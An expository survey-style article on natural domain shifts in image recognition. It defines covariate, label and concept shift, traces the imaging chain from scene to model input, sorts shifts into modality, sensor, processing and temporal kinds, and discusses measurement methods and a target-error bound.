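# Natural Domain Shifts in Images: Modality, Sensor, Processing and Change over Time

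## What a domain shift is and how an image reaches a recogniser

An image recogniser is a model that maps a picture to a label, such as "cup" or "stop sign". A domain shift is a difference between the pictures it learned from and the pictures it has to label in use. Madavath, Aubeeluck and colleagues (2026), in *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start*, trained a recogniser of rotary milling tools only on manufacturers' catalogue photographs. It scored 0.916 for head shape and tooth profile combined on catalogue pictures kept out of training, but on ordinary photographs of real tools its accuracy on tooth profile was only 0.603.

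Nobody had tampered with those photographs. A combined score cannot be higher than the score for either attribute alone, so accuracy on tooth profile fell from at least 0.916. Accuracy on head shape stayed much higher, at 0.889. With only 52 real photographs for profile and 45 for shape, each figure is uncertain by 0.10 to 0.15 either way. The loss on tooth profile is therefore surely real, but there may be no loss on head shape. Converting every picture to greyscale, in both training and testing, raised accuracy on the real photographs by 0.22, more than any other change the team tried. The team thinks the network had learned to use the catalogue's colour grading as a shortcut, which no factory camera reproduces.

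### What can differ between two domains

*Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of ways to train models for domains they have not seen, defines a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every pairing of an input X with a label Y. The definition also includes the space of inputs, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is an array of 150,528 numbers and a sound recording belongs to a different space. The source is the domain the recogniser learned from, and the target is the domain where people use it. If P is the source distribution and Q is the target distribution, a domain shift means that P(X,Y) ≠ Q(X,Y).

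That formula is a bit too general to help anyone fix a shift. The joint distribution factors as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), so we can ask which factor changed. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reviewed the literature in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and found researchers using the same name for incompatible things. Their own definitions are roughly as follows.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same: P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (Gojić, Vincan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of traffic signs photographed where it rarely snows, and then the same signs in heavy snow, where a stop sign looks different but keeps its label.

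In a label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) while P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). Suppose deer and boar are equally common at one wildlife camera, but deer make up 80% of the animals at another. A dark blur that fits both animals equally well is a deer with probability 0.5 at the first camera and 0.8 at the second. The best answer for the same picture therefore changes, even though neither animal looks different.

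In a concept shift, the rule relating images to labels changes, so P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X), while the distribution of images stays the same, P(X) = Q(X). For example, one labelling guide counts a pickup as a car and another counts it as a truck. Improving the cameras or the image quality will not help with this.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, and label shift only where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. A photograph could fit either case, because the cat in the room causes the cat in the picture, but the label in a dataset usually comes from a person looking at the finished picture. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) use a causal model in which the image and the task together determine the label. Under that model, a change of camera counts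 as a covariate shift.

Real shifts also rarely change only one factor. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it uncommon for both to change at once, and considered such cases impossible to solve at the time, but they seem to have underestimated how often this happens with pictures. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, includes wildlife camera photographs that differ in lighting, colour, angle, background and vegetation, and also in how often each animal appears. The milling tools have the same mixture on a small scale, since the real photographs cover only seven of the fifteen tooth profiles in the catalogue.

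It is also hard to check that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, because a studio photograph and a workshop photograph are never the same array of numbers, so there is no shared X at which to compare labels. A common labelling standard can substitute for this check. For the milling tools, German industrial standards define the head shapes (DIN 8032) and the cuts (DIN 8033).

### From the scene to the model's input

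Drenkow and colleagues describe an image X as the end of a causal chain in which objects and their surroundings make up a scene, a sensor records it, and a rendering step may alter the recording. An ordinary digital photograph goes through more steps than these.

1. Scene: the objects, their arrangement and their background fix what there is to record.
2. Light: lamps or the sun illuminate the surfaces, and the colour that reaches the camera depends on the light as well as on the surface.
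3. Lens: the glass focuses this light on the sensor, sets how much of the scene fits in, and adds some blur and distortion of its own.
4. Sensor: a grid of tiny light detectors measures how much light arrives during the exposure, usually through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, with some random noise.
5. Raw data: the camera stores or passes on these readings as numbers, typically with one colour per grid point, which is not yet a picture anyone would want to look at.
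6. Image signal processor (ISP): this hardware or software fills in the missing colours, corrects for the colour of the light, reduces noise, sharpens and adjusts contrast.
7. Compressed file: an encoder, very often JPEG, throws away fine detail to make the file smaller.
8. Decoding: a software library turns the file back into a grid of pixel values.
9. Resizing: another routine crops the grid or blends neighbouring pixels until the picture has the size the model expects.
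10. Model input: the program rescales the pixel values to the numerical range used in training and hands the array to the recogniser.

A change at any of these links alters P(X), and it is classed as a change of signal, device, processing or the world itself according to where it enters. The order of the links matters because detail lost at one link does not come back at a later one. Changes at different links can also degrade an image in similar ways. For example, a badly focused lens blurs a picture, and so does shrinking it and enlarging it again.

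The later links are easy to overlook because nobody sees them happen. RxRx1, one of the *WILDS* datasets, shows how much information they can remove. The original microscope images have 2048 by 2048 pixels, six colour channels and 16 bits per value. To keep the dataset manageable, its makers halved the width and height, cut the depth to 8 bits, kept the central 256 by 256 pixels and dropped three channels. The resulting images contain 1/256 as many bits as the originals.

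The size to which images are resized can alone change a recogniser's accuracy. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin, 2026) used DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, to match photographs from Walmart shops to catalogue pictures of the same products. The model found the right product 49.77% of the time with images of 224 pixels a side, and 53.83% with 384 pixels. The larger size applied to both the shop photographs and the catalogue pictures, so the difference doesn't by itself show a domain shift.

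Researchers have studied some of these steps more than others. Drenkow and colleagues found 53 studies of non-adversarial robustness up to July 2021. Of these, 25 looked specifically at sensor problems, such as noise and blur, and only seven at rendering problems, such as compression.

### Natural shifts, attacks and unknown classes

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered in order to make a model fail. In the usual setup the attacker has a picture x with label y and a model f, and looks for a small perturbation δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

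maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small, often too small to see. The search for δ uses f, so the choice of δ depends on the model, whether the attacker knows its internal weights or can only send it pictures and observe its answers. Fog, a new lens or a JPEG encoder also turns x into a different picture x′, but the change does not depend on the recogniser. Drenkow and colleagues make the same distinction.

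The size of the change does not distinguish a natural shift from an attack. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, easily exceeds the limits that attackers work under, but it is still natural in this sense. A tester who tries a thousand fog settings and keeps the one that most degrades a particular model's performance has started to attack that model, even if every picture looks like an ordinary foggy street.

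Drenkow and colleagues also distinguish a rare picture from a shifted domain. They treat snow in Florida as an unlikely draw from an unchanged distribution, whereas taking a street-sign recogniser to another country changes the distribution itself. A wider definition of natural shift includes any difference between source and target that nobody chose in order to make a model fail. Under that definition, a test set made up only of snowy pictures is also shifted, because its P(X) differs from that of the training set, however rare snow is outside. The distinction still matters when interpreting a score. If a recogniser loses 30 points of accuracy in snow and it snows on one day in a thousand, its average accuracy across all days drops by 0.03 points.

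Classes absent from training are a separate problem. *WILDS* mentions BDD-Anomaly, a set of driving scenes with all motorcycles, trains and bicycles removed from the training images only. A recogniser whose fixed list of labels omits trains cannot label one correctly, however clear the picture, so ideally it would abstain.

This depends on how the recogniser works. The Walmart system compares a shop photograph with catalogue pictures, so adding a product requires only a new catalogue picture. When Zhang and colleagues removed every product in their test from the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.73% to 80.23%.

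### How to measure what a shift costs

Subtracting a model's score on target pictures from its score on held-out source pictures can overstate the effect of a domain shift, because the target pictures may be harder in themselves, as *WILDS* explains. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to tell apart where the crop grows densely, and even a model trained only on dense fields would do poorly there. Earlier work tended to use this kind of comparison, and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) reports a "% drop" between the result within one dataset and the average result across different ones.

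So one needs a third number, the accuracy on the target of a model trained on the target. Writing A(source, target) for the accuracy of a model trained on the source and tested on the target, the drop splits in two:

A(source, source) − A(source, target) = [A(source, source) − A(target, target)] + [A(target, target) − A(source, target)].

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the drop in performance caused by the shift. For a fair comparison, the two models should have the same design and a similar amount of training data. This is usually impractical, because anyone with that many labelled target pictures would have trained on them in the first place. On several datasets, *WILDS* instead replaces some of the source training pictures with target ones, keeping the total about the same. The resulting model has to fit both domains at once, so it may do somewhat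 worse on the target than a model trained only on target pictures.

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | With target pictures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth profiles (Madavath and colleagues) | at least 91.6% | 60.3% | none given |
| Wheat heads (*WILDS*) | about 77% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Treated cells, RxRx1 (*WILDS*) | 35.9% | 29.9% | 39.8% |
| Shop products (Zhang and colleagues) | none given | 53.8% | 80.7% |

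The wheat model, which dates from 2020–21 like the cell model, loses about 27 points between source and target. Training on some target images recovers 13.7 of them. By this estimate, domain shift causes about half of the loss and harder fields cause the rest.

The error goes the other way for the cells, where the task is to tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, in batches of experiments that were not in training. Plain subtraction gives 6 points, but the comparison on the same kind of target pictures gives 9.9. The target happened to contain fewer cells of a type that is difficult for the model, which hid part of the damage. I am a little cautious about the 39.8%, however, because the mixed training set took one of the two pictures from each well of cells and the test kept the other, so the model had already been trained on a closely related picture for each test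 picture.

The same kind of leak can inflate source accuracy. The milling-tool catalogue shows the same physical tool under several surface finishes, so a random split put near-identical pictures on both sides and raised catalogue accuracy to about 0.97. Madavath and colleagues noticed this and regrouped the pictures by tool before taking the measurements above.

The Walmart figures have a different limitation. They include no source accuracy to compare with the 53.8%, because DINOv3 is a general model that was never trained specifically on the catalogue. The further training also taught the model to tell similar packages apart, which it would need to do even with perfect photographs. The 27-point gain is therefore, at best, an upper estimate of the accuracy lost to the shift itself. *OPA-Pack* (2025), a robot packing system, has a comparable pair of results. It identified 96.38% of objects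 with its full set of reference pictures and 55.00% when the set included no real images.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison. It trained the same kind of model on several large image collections and tested each model on all of them, measuring loss on a self-supervised task that needs no labels. Lower loss is better. Models trained and tested on the same collection reached 1.761 on YFCC and 1.759 on CC. The YFCC model's loss on CC was 2.202, and the CC model's loss on YFCC was 1.971. Because the two collections are so close in difficulty, a harder test collection is unlikely to explain the extra loss.

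The third number is sometimes unnecessary. *WILDS* splits its wildlife cameras at random between training and testing, with over 200 in the training set, so there is little reason to expect the test cameras to be harder as a group. Comparing the two scores directly is therefore probably fair: 47.0 on the training cameras and 31.0 on the test cameras, using a measure that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

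None of these subtractions separates a change in the inputs from a change in the labelling rule. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to do it. They define a shared distribution S, concentrated on inputs that are common in both domains. Let L(P,S) be the model's average loss when the labels follow the source rule and the inputs come from S, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

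L(Q,Q) − L(P,P) = [L(P,S) − L(P,P)] + [L(Q,S) − L(P,S)] + [L(Q,Q) − L(Q,S)].

The first bracket is large when the target has more of the familiar inputs on which the model already did poorly, and reweighting the training data may be enough. A large middle bracket means the labelling rule has changed, which usually requires new labels. The last bracket covers inputs that were rare or missing in training, and the remedy is to collect them.

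To find S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which domain an input came from, and give the most weight to inputs it cannot classify confidently. This can fail with images. If every catalogue photograph has a white studio background and no workshop photograph does, the classifier is always right and the domains appear to have almost no overlap. The method can compare features computed from the images instead of the pixels, but the result then depends on the choice of features.

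## Sorting natural shifts by their cause

Covariate, label and concept shift are defined by which probabilities change. An engineer can use them to distinguish a change in the images from a change in the labelling rule, but not to tell whether the cause is in the camera, the software or the scene. Sorting shifts by the stage of the imaging chain where the change occurred helps to find the cause.

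Let s be a scene, including its light, and let y be its label. At time t, these pairs follow a distribution P_t(S,Y). The measurement m covers the lens, the sensor and settings such as exposure time, and produces the raw recording r = m(s). The processing p covers all the software after that, from the image signal processor to the final resizing, and produces the model's input x = p(r). Since x = p(m(s)), a shift must come from a change in P_t, m or p. Random sensor noise makes any two shots of the same scene differ a little, so m has changed only if the sensor's typical response or noise has changed.

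A change in m can mean a new device or a new physical quantity, which gives four kinds of shift in all.

| Kind of shift | What changes | How the target input could have come about |
|---|---|---|
| Processing shift | p | From the same raw file, with other software |
| Sensor shift | m, for the same physical quantity | From the same scene, with another device or other settings |
| Modality shift | m, for another physical quantity | From the same scene, but only with another kind of measurement |
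| Non-stationary data generation | P_t | Only by waiting |

A target picture belongs to the first category in the table whose description fits it. For example, suppose the source is a set of ordinary photographs of milk cartons. A heavily compressed photograph is a processing shift, because it could have come from the same raw file. A photograph from a better camera may show small print that the original sensor did not resolve. This is a sensor shift, because it requires a new recording, but still of visible light. A depth map, which stores the distance to each point, is a modality shift because it requires another kind of measurement. If the dairy redesigns the carton next year, that is a change over time, because no camera can record the new design today.

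### Limits of the tests

In the raw-file test, the new software has to be one fixed pipeline that runs on every file without being told what is in it. Otherwise the test would allow a program that ignores the raw file and always draws a horse. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) use a similar criterion in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*. They call a shifted picture physically faithful if the changed software could have produced it from raw data.

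The answer also depends on which domain is the source, because software can only work with what the sensor recorded, as Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*.

Sorting shifts by cause can be difficult, as an experiment with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, shows. In *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2022) wanted to isolate the effect of changing the scanner. They deleted every other beam from 64-beam street scans to imitate a 32-beam scanner. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, which compares the predicted region for each class with the true one. Of six networks trained on the full scans, one fell from 58.8 to 39.1 and the other five lost between 4.6 and 7.6 points.

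This is a processing shift under the raw-file test because the 32-beam scans come from the same recordings. It was meant to simulate a sensor shift, which would be the right name if the scans came from a real 32-beam scanner. The test finds the mildest change that could have produced the target, but when the actual cause is known, it should decide the name. Even then, the test is useful because it shows that a tester can imitate the new device without buying one.

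The same-scene test has a weakness too, because two sensors can be at the same place at the same time and still not record quite the same scene. Sanchez and colleagues also used a dataset in which two different scanners recorded the same streets. One of their networks scored 44.2 on scans from a rotating scanner and 22.2 on scans from a solid-state scanner. But the rotating scanner covers the full circle around the car, while the solid-state scanner covers only the 60 degrees in front.

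Time causes a different difficulty, because m and p can also change over the years. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) studies detectors that separate generated images from real ones. It writes the finished images and their labels as a distribution P_t(x,y), which changes as new generators appear, people edit images and platforms process them. This is a fair description of what a detector faces, but it uses one symbol for both a new generator and a new upload filter. In the fourfold division, the subscript t applies only to scenes and labels, so a firmware update is a processing shift even though it arrives on a particular date.

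### Borderline cases

**A traffic camera may switch to infrared at night.** Silicon sensors respond to near-infrared light with wavelengths up to about 1100 nanometres, as *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) explains, so an ordinary colour camera has a filter to block it. *An Integrated Enhancement Solution for 24-hour Colorful Imaging* (2020) describes a common surveillance design in which the camera removes this filter when the light gets too weak and an infrared lamp illuminates the scene.

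The switch from daytime colour to night-time infrared seems better classed as a modality shift than a sensor shift, with the band of wavelengths treated as part of the physical quantity. The chip is the same and both pictures record the intensity of light, but two shirts of the same colour can reflect very different amounts of infrared, so no colour correction would turn the daytime picture into the night-time one. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025), a survey of methods for finding the same person in images from different cameras, also calls this a modality gap and distinguishes it from variation in the environment.

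The boundary is a matter of degree, because even the red filters of two ordinary cameras don't pass exactly the same wavelengths. Near infrared is close to the boundary, and thermal imaging is well beyond it. *Color Space Learning for Cross-Color Person Re-Identification* (2024) notes that near-infrared images keep details such as clothing patterns, while thermal images usually show little texture.

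Nightfall also changes the scene, with headlights on and fewer people about, so the switch combines a modality shift with a change in P_t. Removing the filter at noon would separate the two. The camera's day–night flag may not reliably indicate which pictures are infrared. According to *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), that flag typically comes from either the state of the filter or exposure data, and only the filter's state shows directly which light reached the sensor.

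Sometimes the camera's trigger changes along with the lighting and the sensor. The wildlife camera in *Exploiting Depth Information for Wildlife Monitoring* (2021) switches at sunrise and sunset between a colour camera and a separate infrared camera. It detects motion by comparing colour images during the day and with a passive infrared detector at night. If the two triggers miss different animals, the change of trigger will itself alter the mix of species in the night pictures, independently of darkness and of how infrared pictures look.

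**Phone night modes.** A simple camera makes each picture from one exposure. A night mode merges several, and *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) gives two to eight frames as typical for such methods. If "the same raw file" means a single frame, no software could produce the merged picture from it, so the night mode looks like a sensor shift. If it means the whole burst, merging is a processing step. The second reading is more practical because an engineer who has all the frames can redo the merging.

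A night mode is both a sensor shift and a processing shift, because both m and p differ from those of an ordinary shot. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) explains that frames captured before the shutter press can be exposed for at most 66 milliseconds each, because the viewfinder has to keep moving smoothly. The night mode of Google's Pixel phones captures its frames after the press and can expose each one for over 300 milliseconds if little in the scene is moving. It may also use a colour correction trained on night scenes.

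A further complication is that the phone chooses these settings based on the scene. *Computational Long Exposure Mobile Photography* (2023) describes a system that schedules frames according to the motion it estimates when the user presses the button. The rule for choosing settings is part of m. If the phone's owner starts taking pictures at night, m and p stay the same and only the scenes change, but the pictures may look as if they came from another camera.

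**Scanned old photographs.** These images have gone through the chain of recording and processing twice. For example, a film camera recorded a street in 1960 and a laboratory made a print, which a scanner recorded decades later. Compared with a modern photograph of the same street, the scan has a sensor shift (film), a processing shift (developing, printing and later the scanner's software) and a change in P_t, because the cars and clothes are different. Fading doesn't fit any of these categories very well, because it happens over time but changes the print rather than the street.

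The first run of the chain can't be tested by experiment, because nobody can go back to 1960 and photograph it with a phone. The second is easy to test by putting one print through two scanners. Baek and colleagues did something similar in ImageNet-ES. They showed 2,000 existing photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with different camera settings, with the ceiling lamps on or off. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a later version, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures because a print's appearance depends on the light in the room, while a monitor produces its own light. In both datasets the original photograph stays fixed, so any loss between settings comes from the second run.

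**Sketches and paintings.** Neither of the two ways to fit a sketch of a horse into the scheme works well. The first treats the sheet of paper in front of the scanner as the scene, which changes P(S,Y) even though no time has passed. The second treats the artist as the measuring device in place of the camera. Artists leave things out, exaggerate, and draw horses that never existed, so there may be no scene s to compare the sketch with.

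Other authors classify hand-made pictures differently. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses photographs and cartoons of cats and dogs as its example of covariate shift, which is defensible but doesn't identify the cause of the shift. Csurka's survey of domain adaptation groups paintings and sketches with near-infrared pictures as "images of different types". That is accurate, but a painter doesn't follow a fixed physical law as an infrared camera does, so hand-made pictures are best left outside the four kinds of shift. If a program traces the edges in a photograph, however, the result is a processing shift, even if it looks like a pencil drawing.

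A renderer calculates simulated images from a computer model of a scene. Going from simulated training images to real ones replaces the invented streets, the idealised camera and the software that finishes the image all at once. None of the tests is conclusive, since simulated images have no raw file or real scene behind them. The three symbols are still useful here because a programmer can change them separately, for example by rendering the same model street with more sensor noise, or by keeping the simulated camera and putting different cars in the street.

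### Combinations of causes

Because many cases fall into two or three kinds at once, the scheme describes each shift by three properties instead of assigning it to a single category. The measurement can stay the same, move to another device or move to another physical quantity, while p and P_t can each stay the same or change. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, one of which is no shift.

To find out how much each change costs, one can make the changes one at a time. Write L(P,m,p) for a fixed model's average loss, and put a prime on whatever belongs to the target. Then

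L(P′,m′,p′) − L(P,m,p) = [L(P,m,p′) − L(P,m,p)] + [L(P,m′,p′) − L(P,m,p′)] + [L(P′,m′,p′) − L(P,m′,p′)].

The brackets give the accuracy lost to the new processing, the new measurement and the new scenes, in that order. The total loss is the same whatever order the changes are made in, but the loss attributed to each change may differ. Suppose a noisier sensor alone lowers accuracy by 4 points and stronger compression alone lowers it by 3, but together they lower it by 15 because the compression removes detail that the noise had already made faint. The loss attributed to the sensor is then 12 points if the compression changes first and 4 if the sensor does. Both figures are correct, so a study that reports only one should state what else had already changed.

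### Other ways to divide shifts

Amos Storkey wrote the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela's edited volume *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009). One of his first examples is a camera company that developed recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for other cameras. His taxonomy has six entries: simple covariate shift, prior probability shift, sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift and source component shift. In source component shift, the data come from several sources whose proportions change.

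Storkey uses "domain shift" much more narrowly than most people do now. He assumes that a hidden quantity x₀ determines the label, but the recogniser receives only x = f(x₀). A domain shift is a change in f. For example, two cameras can differ in gamma correction, the curve that relates recorded brightness to pixel values. In the notation above, x₀ is the scene and f is m followed by p, so his term covers processing, sensor and modality shifts without naming them separately. This suits his purpose of estimating f from the data, because it makes little difference to the statistics whether a lens or a program altered the brightness. The distinction matters more to a camera company, which can change its software much more easily than the lenses it has already sold.

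Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a similar account based on cause and effect. The hidden variable is now the patient's real anatomy Z, and the image X is an imperfect measurement of it. They first determine whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image by asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. A doctor's outline of a tumour on a scan would change, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would not change, so in that case the disease causes the image. They then distinguish five shifts.

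- Population shift: P(Z) changes, for example because the patients are older. This applies where the image causes the label.
- Annotation shift: roughly concept shift, for example because another hospital grades the same image differently. This also applies where the image causes the label.
- Prevalence shift: roughly label shift, for example because the disease is more common. This applies where the label causes the image.
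- Manifestation shift: P(Z|Y) changes, because the disease shows itself differently in the body. This also applies where the label causes the image.
- Acquisition shift: P(X|Z) changes, in either case, through the scanner, resolution, contrast, modality or protocol.

Castro and colleagues make fine distinctions among patients and labels but put everything about the recording into acquisition shift, so a switch from CT to MRI counts as the same kind of change as a switch between two MRI scanners. The fourfold division does almost the reverse. It separates those two changes but has only P_t for most of what Castro and colleagues distinguish. Their division is better for deciding whether reweighting the data could help, but less useful for deciding whether to save the raw files. Reweighting can correct directly for a change in the prevalence of a disease, for instance, if nothing else has changed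 and the new prevalence is known.

Computer vision researchers have usually been less formal. In *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) list changes in camera, resolution, lighting, background, viewpoint and post-processing as typical causes, and note that in the extreme case all of them change together. A change of camera is a sensor shift, and a change in post-processing is a processing shift. Resolution could be either, depending on whether the sensor or the software limits it. Lighting, background and viewpoint belong to the scene, but they can change without time passing. The list leaves out other modalities and changes in the objects themselves.

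Baek and colleagues divide shifts into fewer categories: composition, environment and camera sensor. They use "environment" to mean the light. Giving light its own category has some appeal because an engineer can often change the lighting without touching the objects. They class zooming and tilting the camera under composition, although zooming alters the lens, so it belongs to m.

For LiDAR, Sanchez and colleagues divide domain shift into three components. Sensor shift comes from the scanner and its setup. Appearance shift, which includes weather, means that the same kinds of object look different, as when cars are larger or trees have lost their leaves. Scene shift means that different objects are present, such as traffic lights in a city but not on a motorway. Appearance shift is roughly a change in P(S|Y) and scene shift a change in P(Y), so this division describes the world in more detail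 than a single P_t does. Fog is hard to classify even with this division, since it comes from the weather but adds noise to the recording.

None of their three components is specifically for processing, although they name firmware as a source of shift. They suspected that reflectivity, a measure of how strongly each surface returns the laser light, is very sensitive to changes of sensor and firmware. Removing reflectivity from the input raised one network's score from 36.9 to 45.4 on scans from a Chinese university campus, but lowered its score on the source data from 63.8 to 62.3. The scanner and the streets changed along with the firmware, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from processing. Listing processing separately would at least have drawn attention to this question.

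### Shifts that the scheme covers badly

Geography is the most obvious cause missing from the list of modality, sensor, processing and time. A recogniser trained on German streets may do badly in India on the same day, with the same camera and software. The wildlife camera images in *WILDS* also shift geographically, since the test pictures come from new places. Work on aerial photography usually lists geography as one of the main causes of shift. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), which covers the detection of rooftop solar panels, follows earlier work in naming geographical scenery and acquisition conditions as the two primary sources of shift.

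One fix is to let the distribution depend on place as well as time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes data as non-stationary in both. Still, there is good reason to keep the two apart, because we can test a recogniser on photographs of Indian streets now but must wait to test it on photographs of next year's cars.

Population has the same problem as geography. Two hospitals in one city can have identical scanners and very different patients. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) nearly matches the fourfold division, listing modality, scanning protocol and change over time, but it adds patient demographics as a separate cause and notes that children's images differ markedly from adults'. Castro and colleagues give an example in which population and device change together. Researchers train a model on prostate scans collected mainly from younger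 men on a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, and hospitals then use it on scans of older men taken on 1.5-tesla scanners. Adjusting the images to look alike would at best correct for the scanner, and the difference in age would remain.

Artistic style does not really fit the scheme, for the reasons given under sketches and paintings, but several well-known robustness tests rely on it. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) sorts vision datasets by corruption, noise, style and environment. Its style group includes PACS, DomainNet and ImageNet-R, which contain drawings or paintings. A good score on these datasets is not direct evidence that a model will handle a new lens or JPEG setting.

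This classification also omits concept shift, in which the labelling rule changes while the scenes, m and p stay the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes concept shift as the hardest kind to handle, because neither reweighting nor aligning the images can guarantee a correct result.

Finally, a shift can come from how a dataset's makers chose its images. If they throw away every noisy scan, the remaining scans will look as if they came from a better machine. Castro and colleagues treat this separately, as selection bias, and note that its effect resembles an acquisition shift. Checking the hospital's scanner for faults would not help here, because the same scanner made the training images.

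## Why a changed input lowers accuracy

Sorting shifts by their cause doesn't explain why a recogniser would make more mistakes after one. A blurred photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, and there is a reasonable argument, with three premises, that covariate shift should not lower accuracy at all.

1. The rule linking images to labels is the same in the target: P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X).
2. The model has learned that rule.
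3. The model has learned it wherever the target images lie, including places where training images were rare.

If all three premises hold, the model gives the best possible answer to every target image, so a change in P(X) is no reason to retrain it. Accuracy can still fall, because even a perfect model will make more mistakes if the target has more images that nobody could label from the pixels alone. With real recognisers, all three premises can fail.

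### Where the argument breaks down

The labelling rule, P(Y|X), can change even when every object keeps its label. People who believe the rule stays the same are often thinking about scenes, but the model only receives images. Suppose a sharp camera photographs wooden and plastic spoons. Wood shows its grain, so a smooth brown surface is always plastic. A blurrier camera smooths the grain away, so the same pixels could now show either material. P(Y|X) has changed because a different set of scenes can now produce the same image. The rule may stay the same if the labels come from someone looking at the finished photographs, since that person would also mistake the wood for plastic.

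Training doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right rule either. It lowers the average loss on source images, so the model may learn any rule that agrees with the correct one on nearly all of those images. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a rule that detects large animals on grass scores as well as one that detects cows.

The average training loss weights each picture by its probability in the source, so mistakes on pictures with zero probability do not affect training. A network trained on colour photographs will still return a label for an infrared one, but nothing in its training pushed that label towards the right answer.

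### A changed mixture and an unseen input

A model can lose a lot of accuracy without meeting anything new. Suppose it labels 95% of sharp images and 60% of blurred images correctly. In the source, 90% of the images are sharp and 10% are blurred, so its accuracy is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%.

In the target, 30% are sharp and 70% are blurred:

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%.

The model, the labelling rule and the accuracy on each kind of image are the same in both domains. The 21-point loss in overall accuracy comes entirely from the change in the proportions of each kind of image.

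With the same numbers, a 10-point improvement on blurred images would add 7 points to the model's target accuracy but only 1 point to its source accuracy. Developers usually have the source figure when choosing a model, so they may leave it weak on blurred images. Giving those images more weight in training should help unless the blur has destroyed the evidence, in which case 60% may be the best possible accuracy on them.

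Reweighting source accuracy cannot predict accuracy on inputs unlike anything in training, because the source data provides no accuracy for them. If 20% of the target images are infrared, the source had none, and the model is right on 90% of the rest, its target accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many infrared images it gets right. Tests on source images cannot narrow that range.

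Cai and colleagues' method for splitting up a loss of accuracy doesn't quite separate these two cases. It uses a shared distribution that weights each input in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the input's probabilities in the source and the target. For the sharp and blurred images, this distribution is 72% sharp and 28% blurred, and the model scores 85.2% on it. The method therefore attributes 6.3 of the 21 points lost to harder but familiar inputs, none to a changed labelling rule, and 14.7 to inputs that were rare or missing in training, even though one training image in ten was blurred. Infrared images have p = 0, so the method also attributes the loss on them to rare or missing inputs. Cai and colleagues themselves warn that the division between the two input terms may not mean very much.

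### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how bad the target error can get. For a task with two labels and a model h from a class of models H, such as all the possible weight settings of one network,

ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ.

The source error ε_source(h) is the share of source images that h gets wrong, which a held-out test set can estimate.

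The divergence d compares the source and target domains by how often pairs of models in H disagree on images from each. It is twice the largest difference, for any pair, between the disagreement rate on source images and the rate on target images. Calculating d requires no labels because it depends only on the models' predictions.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, the model in H for which this sum is lowest. If λ is large, no single model in H works well in both domains, so training on the source is unlikely to produce one.

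The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree, so its target error is at most that of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

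The bound is loose for the sharp and blurred images. A flexible class will contain two models that agree on every sharp image and disagree on every blurred one. They disagree on 10% of source images and 70% of target images, so ½d is 0.6. The source error is 0.085, so even if λ were zero, the bound would be 0.685, while the actual target error is 0.295. If no model in the class has a lower combined source and target error than this one, λ is 0.085 + 0.295 = 0.38 and the bound is 1.065, which gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

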